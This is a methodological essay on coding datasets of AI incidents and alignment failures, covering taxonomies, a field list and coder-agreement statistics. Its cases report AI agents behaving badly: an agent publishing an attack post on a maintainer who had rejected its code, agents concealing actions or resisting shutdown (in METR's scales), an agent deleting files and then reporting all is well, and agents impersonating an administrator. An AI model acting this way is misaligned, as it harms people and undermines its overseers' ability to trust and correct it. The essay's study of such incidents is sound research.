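| GMF | What the system was for | The technical cause | "Known" or "potential" beside each label |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Timing | Main cause; intent | Definitions refer to how a source presents the event |
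| Agent Incident Registry | How the event became public; whether anyone suffered harm | Whether the agent, a person or an attacker played the main part | "Unknown" values; a flag for debatable cases |
| METR's collection | What the agent did | Whether it acted "knowingly"; whether it meant to conceal something | A general warning that public accounts are often thin |

CSET's fields don't require coders to identify a motive. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video, because an outsider can verify a broken arm but people often disagree about distress. However, a dataset with only these fields can't distinguish an alignment failure from an ordinary software bug if both destroyed the same files.

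GMF's coders have to name a cause, but they can mark it as uncertain. If a face recognition system fails on some groups of people, they might enter unrepresentative training data as a "potential" cause until an investigation confirms it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that such uncertainty is unavoidable when the evidence consists of incomplete public reports. However, "potential" covers both near certainties and guesses. Labeling is also slow. When AIID had more than 750 incidents, 188 had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels, and according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the full database.

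MIT's intent field requires coders to judge motive. They record whether a source presents the outcome as expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal". This is a familiar judgment when the main cause is a person, but when it is an AI system, the coder must first attribute a goal to the system. Relying on the source's presentation makes the task easier, but it also means that the field records what journalists wrote. If reporters began to describe the same behaviour as scheming, the share of failures coded as intentional would rise even though the systems had not changed.

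The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to what a study of alignment failures needs. Its coders must record how each event started, what the agent did, how independently it acted and what safeguards were in place. They judge independence by what the agent did in the event, not by how the product is marketed. Replit's agent, for instance, counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval while working on a task a user had given it. The coders also record whether the agent itself acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on.

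But sources may lack the evidence to fill a required field. Kumar and colleagues found no source information about safeguards for 390 of the 487 records, and the field for tool access is "unknown" in every one. They rightly treat unmentioned safeguards as missing information, since an article may not mention a safeguard that existed. They also flagged 113 records because the agent's role was debatable, and tested how much these records could change the share involving real harm. By their coding, 33 percent of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. The figure ranged from 27 to 42 percent when they assigned all the debatable records in whichever way lowered or raised it most.

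That range is useful to publish, but it covers only one source of error. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest: their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked all the records but could see the first coder's labels, so the registry provides no evidence on whether independent coders would agree.

METR's collection goes furthest in recording motive. It uses two scales, defined in a progress report (METR, 2026). One measures how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, and the other measures what it did to avoid detection. Some of METR's examples of deception leave traces that a coder could check, such as false statements to users or erased files. Choosing a method to reduce the risk of getting caught is harder to check, because two agents could choose the same method for different reasons.

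In practice, METR's grades depend less on motive than these definitions suggest. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task, and the highest is for agents that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A coder can often assign a tier from the agent's actions alone. Motive matters mainly in deciding which incidents to include, since METR describes the collection as incidents in which agents acted "deliberately".

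METR's evidence for this varies. Eighteen of the cases come from its own evaluations, for which it has transcripts, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic publishes about its models, and METR acknowledges that many public accounts contain little information. A transcript can show that an agent had seen the rule and even restated it before breaking it, which is a reasonable basis for "knowingly", but a two-sentence summary by the developer usually can't show this. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within the tiers, which is slightly awkward because seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's report on that model.

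### A field list for one alignment failure

The field list below follows UCDP in separating what sources show from what coders conclude. Its example is a February 2026 case involving Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed a code submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Summer Yue's agent, looked up his past work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

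The person operating the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and his own analysis in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* on The Shamblog.

| Field | What the coder enters | Entry for the matplotlib case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction given | Exact words, who reported them, and whether the agent had them when it acted | Fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often; "you respond, dont ask me" (operator). A personality file included "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole" | Medium |
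| Permissions held | What the agent could do, and which steps needed approval | Its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine; it could post to GitHub and its website without approval | Medium |
| Action taken | What an onlooker could confirm, with a separate entry for each act | On February 11, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking a named maintainer who had closed its code submission | High |
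| System's statements | Its words, with dates, as statements only | Called the rejection prejudice; later apologized | High for the words, none for the reasons |
| Disclosure | Whom the system told, and when | Linked to the post on GitHub; told the operator about the bad reception afterwards | High for GitHub, medium for the operator |
| Harm | Documented effects, separate from feared ones | Hours of the maintainer's time; feared damage to his reputation | High for the time, low for his reputation |
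| Evidence type | Logs, documents, first-hand or second-hand accounts | Public posts and GitHub activity; the maintainer's account; an anonymous statement; no record of the operator's messages | High |
| Rival explanations | A separate rating for each | In the next table | Varies |

Confidence has its own column because a single value for the whole incident would be misleading. Nobody seriously disputes that the post appeared, but the instructions are known only from the anonymous operator's statement. In the version on Shambaugh's blog, the operator denies ordering the attack, writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and then denies having read the post in advance. The operator almost certainly left out a "not". The Decoder reported that the operator denied initiating or reading the post. A coder should keep the original wording and add a note, because a silent correction would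 hide a judgment that someone else may want to check.

The disclosure field is easy to fill, and it helps distinguish between kinds of behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes the agent's GitHub comment, which linked to the post and told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. Whatever produced the attack, the agent did not try to hide it from its target, unlike an agent that deletes files and then reports that all is well.

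Recording the original informant also makes the evidence look thinner than a count of reports would. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports: four posts by Shambaugh, an article in The Register, and Ars Technica's notice retracting its story. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh writes that an Ars Technica reporter had used AI to generate quotes and attributed them to him. 404 Media wrote in its report on the retraction that there was no way to know from the information online whether MJ Rathbun was really an agent acting on its own.

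### Rating each explanation separately

The coder rates every explanation on a fixed list instead of choosing one cause. "Supported" means that a document or log gives evidence for the explanation, "open" that the evidence is mixed, and "doubtful" that most of the evidence is against it. If the sources contain nothing relevant, the coder enters "no evidence".

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Rating | What the case would then be |
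|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered or approved the post | The operator could message the agent throughout and let it run for six more days | The operator denies it; the agent wrote that guidance came only afterwards | Open | Misuse |
| The operator's personality file made the agent combative | "Don't stand down"; misspellings that look human | The same file forbade being "an asshole" | Supported | Arguable |
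| The agent edited the file until it became combative | The default file invites edits; some lines read like AI text | No public history of edits | Open | Probably an alignment failure |
| An outsider planted hostile text | The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a site where agents post | No record of what it read | No evidence | Misuse |
| The agent couldn't tell that the post was abusive | The post contained invented details | The agent later apologized for its behaviour | Open | Lack of ability |
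| A person posed as an agent | Some Moltbook "agents" are people | Activity day and night for 59 hours | Doubtful | Not an agent failure |

Separate ratings are more accurate here than a single choice, because several of these explanations can be true at once. The operator may have written some combative lines and the agent may have added others, and Shambaugh thinks something like this is most likely. A fixed list also makes coders consider explanations that their source left out. Shambaugh's analysis, for example, has no heading for planted text or lack of ability.

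On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave a 75 percent chance that the agent acted with little involvement from the operator, 20 percent that the operator directed the attack, and 5 percent that there was no agent at all. Entering 75 percent as the probability of an alignment failure would be a mistake, because that figure covers both a personality file that the operator wrote to be combative and one that the agent edited by itself. Shambaugh didn't divide the figure between the two. If the operator wrote the file, one could argue that the agent did roughly what its instructions encouraged.

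The summary at the top of the post still states that the agent "autonomously" wrote and published the attack. A coder who read only the summary would miss the odds and wouldn't learn that the person who knows the case best was fairly unsure of the cause. This is the strongest practical argument for including an informant field and a rating for each explanation.

The activity log shows how the same evidence can help test some explanations but not others. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the post eight hours in. No person keeps that up alone, so the log is strong evidence against someone posing as an agent. It provides very little evidence about whether the operator sent a message in the seventh hour. Shambaugh cites the log as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. That holds for most of its activity,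 but the log doesn't establish who decided on this post.

### If coders record only behaviour

Because the sources show so little about causes, a codebook could drop the inferred fields and record only what systems do. Shambaugh made a case for this in his first post, preserved in full as the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He replied to people who had dismissed OpenClaw agents as computers playing characters that when a man breaks into your house, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. In a later post he added that the degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but changes little for everyone else.

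A serious objection to this is that the cause matters a great deal for preventing the next attack. If the operator ordered the post, the remedy might be rules that make operators traceable and liable. If the agent edited its own personality file, developers could lock the file. If an ordinary instruction to hold its ground was enough to prompt the attack, the problem may lie in how developers train the underlying models. A dataset that recorded only "agent published an attack" would lump these cases together. It also couldn't be used to count alignment failures, because their definition depends on intention and on excluding other causes.

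The objection holds against a dataset with no inferred fields, but not against one that keeps them separate from observed fields. Later readers need the observed fields to revise an inference. In the matplotlib case, a coder working on February 12 would have had to enter "unknown" for most of the instructions and permissions. After the operator came forward, those entries and several ratings would have changed, but the description of the post could have stayed the same. If the coder had written only "agent retaliated autonomously", there would have been only a conclusion to update.

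Coders can also help narrow down the causes by describing behaviour in enough detail. An agent that breaks a rule it has just restated is a different case from one that has lost the rule from memory, as Yue thinks hers had. Settling the cause may still require an investigation with access to the developer's logs, but coders can record such differences long before one begins.

Separate ratings also let coders count alignment failures as a range, much as UCDP's coders do with deaths. Suppose a dataset has 100 incidents in which agents acted against instructions. The evidence establishes an alignment failure in 12 of them and leaves it open in 38, so the low count is 12 and the high count is 50. The next year there are 100 more incidents, but developers have begun to release logs, which establish an alignment failure in 27 and leave only 8 open. Established failures have more than doubled, but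 the true number may not have risen, because the new range of 27 to 35 lies entirely inside the old one.

None of this works if the verbs in the observed fields imply a motive. "Retaliated", "lied" and "covered up" all describe a reason as well as an act. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to "rogue" on similar grounds, as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues. He also quotes a more careful account of an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to work on tasks together. According to that account, an agent had copied an administrator's username, replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, and the reasons for such tricks were unknown.

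Even that description says the agents pretended to be the administrator. A stricter entry would record that an agent created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's, and would list impersonation as a possible explanation. The same rule has to cover an agent that deletes a log file, which looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or hiding evidence. It is therefore worth applying here, though coders would find it tedious and it may seem pedantic for a trick this blatant.

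## Measuring whether coders agree

Even a carefully worded rule is of little use if coders apply it differently. Suppose two coders independently read the same 1,000 reports and each marks 20 as alignment failures, but they have only 10 in common.

| | Coder B: failure | Coder B: not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: failure | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A: not a failure | 10 | 970 | 980 |
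| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of reports on which the coders gave the same answer. Here it is (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98 percent, even though each coder found only half of the failures that the other found. Comparing their totals wouldn't reveal this disagreement, since both counted 20.

The percentage is high because so few reports describe a failure. A lazy third coder who never marked anything would also agree with either of them on 98 percent of the reports. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

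**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if they assigned labels at random, each using "failure" as often as they really did. Both would choose "failure" for 0.02 × 0.02 of the reports and "not a failure" for 0.98 × 0.98, for a total of 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two coders are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The lazy coder's kappa with either of them is exactly 0. If failures had been common, and each coder had marked 500 reports as failures with 490 marked by both, percent agreement would still be 98 but kappa would be 0.96.

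### Ordered answers and changing coders

Cohen's kappa suits two coders who both read every report and choose among categories with no order, such as fraud, injury and data loss. It works less well for a severity scale, because it treats "minor" against "moderate" as just as bad a disagreement as "negligible" against "catastrophic". Weighted kappa counts distant answers more heavily:

**weighted κ = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)**

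A gap of two steps counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters used a four-point scale to score seven mechanisms for governing AI models in use. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. These ratings give a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The researchers had committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, which is good practice because it removes the temptation to pick the most flattering version afterwards.

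Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the coders' answers pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each coder chooses each category. For the 1,000 reports, alpha is also 0.49. Alpha can handle any number of coders, missing answers, and ordered or numerical fields, so it suits a project whose staff changes. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports about AI models, and the pair of volunteers varied from item to item. Alpha was 0.75 for 140 scores of reports from a model's release and 0.83 for 250 scores of later reports. The paired scores were identical in 85.4 percent of cases and within one point in 96.2 percent.

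Open-ended tags need a different measure of agreement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents and compared their tags with the Jaccard index. For two coders, the index is the number of tags both used divided by the number that either used. Their scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, but the index does not correct for chance agreement, and five incidents are too few to establish much.

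### The dispute over rare labels

Some researchers think kappa is unfair when one answer is much more common than the other. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) describes a test in which pairs of annotators labelled 485 app reviews and agreed 95 percent of the time on average, yet kappa was only moderate. The paper calls this the "kappa paradox" and recommends also reporting percent agreement and a measure such as Gwet's AC1, which was 0.945 for its data.

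AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes/no field, that estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers, so it is close to zero when "yes" is very rare. For the two coders above, AC1 is 0.98.

That is hard to accept for alignment failures. The lazy coder who marks nothing would also have an AC1 of 0.98 with either of the others, despite finding no failures. When the goal is to find a few rare cases, the low kappa is a fair warning that coders may not be identifying them reliably.

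Kappa depends on how common the label is as well as on how accurate the coders are. Suppose each coder catches 90 percent of real failures and wrongly marks 1 percent of other reports, with independent errors. If half the reports describe failures, kappa is 0.80. If only 2 percent do, kappa is 0.57, though the coders are just as accurate. A drop in kappa from one year to the next may therefore mean only that failures have become rarer in the material.

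A project can avoid most of the argument over which agreement measure to use by publishing the full two-by-two table of the coders' labels, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. It should also report agreement on failures alone, which is twice the number of cases both coders labeled as failures, divided by the total number of failure labels the two coders assigned.

| Measure | Result for the 1,000 reports | Where it fits |
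|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | Alongside other measures; misleading alone for rare labels |
| Agreement on failures alone | 50% | Rare labels |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | The same two coders, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | 0.49 (weights change nothing with two categories) | The same two coders, ordered scales |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | Changing coders, missing answers, most types of field |
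| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | Disputed for rare labels |

Papers often translate these numbers into words, usually with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. It labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The cut-offs are conventions, and others use different ones. *CTI-HAL* (2025), which describes a dataset of cyber threat reports, calls everything from 0.8 up "perfect". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.6. Agreement on the seven ratings in *Beyond Training* is "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the weights. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the weighted kappa would have been 0.87, or "almost perfect".

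It is more useful to check how much the disagreement changes the count. In the 1,000 reports, the number of alignment failures is 10 if both coders have to agree and 30 if either one is enough. With that much uncertainty, the dataset can't support a claim that failures rose from 20 to 30.

### Finding events and filling in fields

Those coders received 1,000 reports and only had to label them. In most event datasets, coders also have to pick out the relevant events, and two coders who fill in fields consistently may still pick out different ones. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, treat selecting events and coding them as separate sources of error and note that researchers seldom measure the first. They cite work by Kriesi and colleagues, who used newspapers to record protests in four Western European countries. In paired comparisons, both coders had registered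 only around 60 percent of the events, and a follow-up project reached about 70 percent. The missed events are unlikely to be a random sample, because coders more easily overlook a small protest than one in a headline. This adds to the source bias in the newspapers themselves.

Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen had even worse results in a 2011 study of how UN peacekeeping missions dealt with local governance. Their coders worked from the UN Secretary-General's reports and didn't have to search through newspapers, but according to Demarest and Langer, only 18 to 41 percent of the relevant events were identified by both independent coders. The researchers then had team leaders highlight the events before assistants coded them. In the second stage, two people coded every report on the Central African Republic and 93 percent of those on Angola, but only 28 percent of those on Burundi and 24 percent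 of those on the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Ruggeri and his co-authors found that poor agreement between coders can bias results, not only add random noise as researchers often assume. For example, if careless coders mostly miss small AI failures, such as a few deleted files, the dataset will make the typical failure look more severe than it is.

Having leaders highlight events makes the assistants' work easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the leaders chose the right events. Another leader might have highlighted different ones. To test this, two leaders would have to select events separately.

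Researchers often can't calculate kappa for selection, because nobody can count the events that neither coder noticed. They report overlap instead, and they should say how they define it. In the example, the two coders each found 20 failures, 10 of which they had in common. Their overlap is 33 percent if it is measured against the 30 failures that at least one of them found, or 50 percent if it is measured against the 20 that each found.

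High agreement on fields can hide disagreement about which events to include. Suppose 70 percent of the events that either coder finds are on both lists, and coders agree 90 percent of the time on each of five fields. If disagreements on the fields are independent, the coders produce identical rows for only 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of the events. Reporting only the 90 percent agreement on each field would greatly overstate agreement on the dataset as a whole.

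Published agreement figures for individual fields are scarce, and many conflict datasets on developing countries come with none. Demarest and Langer found kappas in the "substantial" range for event category, actors, deaths and cause, and alphas below 0.77 for several of the same fields.

An agreement coefficient is also hard to find for the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database (MMAD). Rathkamp (2025), in *Review of Nils B. Weidmann (2019): Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database (MMAD)*, describes it as covering political gatherings of at least 25 people in 70 autocracies from 2003 to 2019. Agreement would be easier to study in this database because its makers publish one file with a row for each news report and another with a row for each event.

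The separate file of reports matters because sources contradict each other. Weidmann and Rød (2015) point out in *Making uncertainty explicit* that coders usually have to merge such reports into one event and may fill gaps from their own background knowledge. If two coders then enter different death tolls, one may have missed a report, misread it, or trusted a different source. With a row for each report, researchers can tell which happened. AI incident datasets could do the same with some extra work, since AIID already attaches several reports to one incident.

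### What UCDP's checks secure

UCDP relies on experienced staff and repeated checks. According to UCDP's description of its methods, coders produce 10,000 to 12,000 events a year from about 50,000 news reports. The coders are long-term employees who often follow the same countries for years. Before they start on a new country, they study its geography and administrative divisions. Högbladh adds that the team piloted its precision codes in the summer of 2009 but concedes that people may still interpret them differently.

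Each coder goes through a checklist, and a project manager then repeats similar tests and inspects the locations on a map. Scripts also check identifiers, coordinates and death counts. Some of the more than 50 automatic tests run while a coder is entering data, and others run before a release. The scripts never change entries, so a person has to make each correction, and the tests run again until a manager approves the data.

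This makes the rows consistent with each other and with UCDP's other datasets, but it can't show that a coder read a report correctly. If a report describes seven dead civilians and the coder enters seven dead rebels, the total still adds up and every identifier may be valid. If the coder skips a relevant report, there is no row to test. UCDP acknowledges that its routines can't catch every error in the original coding.

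The weekly meetings have a similar limit, because they can only settle cases that someone has noticed. A coder who confidently misreads a report has no reason to bring it up. Specialization is also a problem, because if one person has coded Sudan for ten years and another Myanmar, a difference between the two countries in the data may partly be a difference between the coders. UCDP could measure this by having each of them code a month of the other's country without seeing the existing entries.

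Neither Högbladh's account of quality assurance nor UCDP's methods page gives an agreement coefficient. Some outside evidence favours UCDP, such as the low error rates that Eck found for Algeria and Burundi. More recently, *The underreported death toll of wars* surveyed UCDP's coders and used their answers to model how many people had plausibly died, producing ranges that it describes as more realistic than the dataset's own low and high estimates. That study addresses deaths that the sources missed, but UCDP's users still have to take it largely on trust that two coders would enter the same number from the same report.

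### CSET's paired annotators

CSET's work on AI incidents produced the kind of data a proper agreement study needs. Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), then discontinued the work, according to its project page. Two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and a random selection went through quality control, according to AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*. AIID also has public pages for individual annotators' records, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*.

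CSET doesn't appear to have published an agreement figure. Other researchers could calculate one from the separate records by matching them on incident number and comparing one field at a time. Krippendorff's alpha would be the natural choice, because the pair of annotators may differ between incidents. Annotators could answer "maybe" to some questions, such as whether the incident involved an AI system, and the researchers would have to decide whether to treat that answer as a separate category or as a midpoint between "yes" and "no". With linear weights, the midpoint would make "yes" against "maybe" half as large a disagreement as "yes" against "no". The researchers would also need to know whether annotators changed their own records after the review, because such changes would make the calculated agreement too high.

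The result would mostly concern fields, since AIID's editors had already chosen the incidents. One exception is whether an incident meets CSET's definition of AI harm, which works like a second inclusion rule. The charts list 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, but only 59 meet the definition. If annotators often disagreed about which incidents meet it, that count could change considerably.

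Answers of "unclear" need separate treatment. The first edition of the taxonomy, which annotators applied to about 100 incidents, had a field for whether the harm happened or was narrowly avoided. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 44 incidents as unclear, 41 as harm caused and 15 as near misses. Two coders who both enter "unclear" agree only that the report doesn't settle the question, so it makes sense to calculate agreement a second time, using only incidents for which at least one coder gave a definite answer.

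The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for a new taxonomy's definitions to be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification, but it doesn't require a test of whether they are. The MIT AI Incident Tracker compares its language model's agreement with experts to the agreement between two experts, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's page on the tracker gives no figure for either.

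### Using disagreement to fix a rule

Agreement tests are most useful while the codebook can still change. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a procedure for sorting 156 failures of AI services by root cause. Two raters independently labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft codebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check the result, the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, and agreement between the new and old labels had a kappa of 0.89.

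One weakness is that the final check may have included incidents the raters had already discussed when they wrote the rules, since five engineers with 31 incidents each would have covered the whole dataset, including the pilot cases. It is better to test a revised rule on reports the coders have not discussed, because coders who have just argued over a case will remember the outcome.

Suppose two coders pilot the field from the earlier example, which records whether an agent disregarded an instruction it still had. They read 60 reports and disagree on 14. Of these, 11 are news stories that say only that an agent "ignored" its user. One coder entered "yes" for them and the other entered "unknown". The codebook needs a rule such as "Enter 'yes' only if a log, screenshot or developer's statement shows that the instruction was available when the agent acted." The coders then try the new rule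 on 60 reports that neither has seen.

If agreement rises, they should check why. It might rise only because both coders now enter "unknown" almost every time, which would mean that press reports don't contain the information and the field can't be used to count alignment failures. They could also include a few cases for which developers have released logs, to check whether the coders' answers are correct.

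The pattern of disagreement matters as much as the amount. If one coder marks 40 failures and another marks only 20 of them, the first is applying a looser standard, and a clearer threshold should help. If both mark 20 but share only 10, as in the example at the start, neither is stricter overall. They may be reading the rule differently or making careless mistakes, and someone has to check the individual cases to find out which.

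Demarest and Langer recommend repeating such tests throughout the coding, because a test at the end may show that much of the work has to be redone. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that studies human rights violations, does this with structured exercises while coding is under way. According to HRDAG's *IRR*, the group calculates agreement for each field separately. This is sensible because an average over all fields could hide poor agreement on one field, such as intent, behind good agreement on an easy one, such as the country. The project should keep both coders' original answers even after they settle on a final one, because nobody can later work out how much they disagreed without them.

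### How many reports to code twice

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value the same coders would reach on the whole dataset. In the study of AI services, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.89 ran from 0.75 to 1.00. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because that interval includes zero, the data can't rule out that the two rankings agree no better than chance.

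Rare labels make the problem much worse. For two coders who use a label equally often, a common large-sample approximation for the number of reports needed is:

**N = (1.96 / m)² × (1 − κ) × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2q(1 − q))]**

Here m is the margin of error on either side at 95 percent confidence, and q is the share of reports that get the label. If the coders expect a kappa of about 0.7, the formula gives roughly these numbers:

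| Share of reports with the label | Margin of ±0.2 | Margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 200 |
| 10% | 140 | 570 |
| 2% | 670 | 2,660 |

By the same formula, even the 1,000 reports in the opening example give a range for kappa of about 0.30 to 0.68, or from "fair" to "substantial". For rare labels, the number of positive cases matters more than the number of reports. To estimate kappa within ±0.1, each coder must mark a little over 50 positive cases, whether these are 2 or 10 percent of the sample.

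This is a problem for the usual advice to double-code 5 to 10 percent of a dataset, which Demarest and Langer repeat. With 1,000 reports and a 2 percent failure rate, such a sample would contain one or two failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, tested agreement on a random 150, or 11.3 percent. Only six of the 1,331 incidents are in its misinformation category, so the sample had a nearly even chance of including none of them.

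Oversampling the likely failures reduces the number of reports a second coder has to read. Suppose a first coder has read 10,000 reports and marked 200 as alignment failures. A second coder could read all 200, mixed with 400 random reports from the other 9,800 and with the first coder's answers hidden. If the second coder marks 4 of those 400 as failures, that suggests the two coders would disagree in this way on about 98 of the 9,800. Researchers have to scale up the counts from the random reports like this before calculating kappa, because failures are far more common among the 600 reports than in the full dataset. The estimate is still rough because it is based on only four such cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 250.

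## Coding with language models and other software

Few projects have the resources for people to read thousands of reports twice, so conflict researchers have tried for decades to automate the reading. By 1994 Philip Schrodt and Deborah Gerner had a program that picked out who did what to whom in news stories. These programs relied on dictionaries. Given a sentence in which Russian artillery "blasted" Chechen positions, they looked up the verb and recorded a military engagement.

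*An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data* (King and Lowe, 2003) reported the first independent test of such a program, which sorted the opening sentences of Reuters stories into 157 types of event. King and Lowe took 711 of these sentences from coverage of the wars in the former Yugoslavia, had eight graduate students agree on the correct event types, and gave the same sentences to three Harvard undergraduates who were new to the task. When every type counted equally, the program was right 26 percent of the time, about as often as the undergraduates, who scored 23, 26 and 32 percent.

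The program did much worse on sentences that described no event. It recognized only 23 percent of these, while the undergraduates recognized 92 to 100 percent. King and Lowe thought this mattered little, because few Reuters stories open without an event and the spurious events looked random. That was reasonable for Reuters, but the same error rate would be disastrous in a search through social media, where almost every post is irrelevant.

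By the 2010s GDELT and ICEWS were coding news from around the world. In the journal *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared the two systems' protest counts for Latin America. The average correlation between the counts was 0.317, when it would have been close to 1 if both systems had measured the same thing well. The correlation with a hand-coded dataset was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. Agreement was higher when counts were compared by week or month instead of by day, and during large waves of protest such as Venezuela's in early 2014.

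The researchers also followed the links in GDELT's protest records. Of the 344,481 records with a working link, only 21 percent remained as true protests after the researchers removed duplicates, planned protests and articles about other things. ICEWS was more accurate but also had duplicates. Both systems produced duplicates partly because they coded single sentences, so a sentence recalling an old protest could be recorded as a new event. GDELT had also kept adding news sources, which made it hard to tell whether a spike came from more protests or more sources.

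Newer systems have dropped the dictionaries. ICEWS's successor, POLECAT, uses neural networks, according to Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* describes a beta service that sorts clusters of news stories into ACLED's categories and gives each event a confidence score between 0 and 1. The service uses none of ACLED's data, so two datasets now have "battles" and "riots" with similar definitions but entirely different coders.

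### Whether a model follows the codebook

Unlike the dictionary programs, a language model can take the codebook itself as input, but it may still label texts by a word's usual meaning instead of the codebook's definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that define "protest" differently. ACLED requires at least three people and excludes hunger strikes, while the CAMEO codebook, which several automated systems use, includes them. A model that used the everyday meaning would label a hunger strike the same way under both codebooks, so one of the labels would be wrong.

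In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) devised seven tests of what models do with a codebook. They ran the first four on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, and the other three on two of those models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Return only labels that are in the codebook | Three of four models did well |
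| Definition recovery | Name the label for a definition copied from the codebook | Three of four did well |
| Codebook examples | Label the codebook's own examples | Three of four did well |
| Order | Give the same answers when the entries change places | All four changed some answers |
| Exclusion rule | Apply an added exception only where it fits | Poor |
| Generic labels | Work with names such as "LABEL_1" | Worse than with real names |
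| Swapped labels | Follow the definitions after the names trade places | Worse than with real names |

For the exclusion test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should change its answer only when both are present. A model that fails this test can't be trusted to apply real exceptions, such as AIID's rule about failures that stay inside testing.

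The models' overall accuracy was also low. Halterman and Keith measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's true cases that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and equals 1 for perfect coding. The best scores were 0.65 for US protests, 0.57 for violence in Pakistan and 0.21 for party manifestos. One model chose "rally" for an article that contained the word but fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Further training on thousands of human-coded examples raised one model's score for Pakistan from 0.53 to 0.82.

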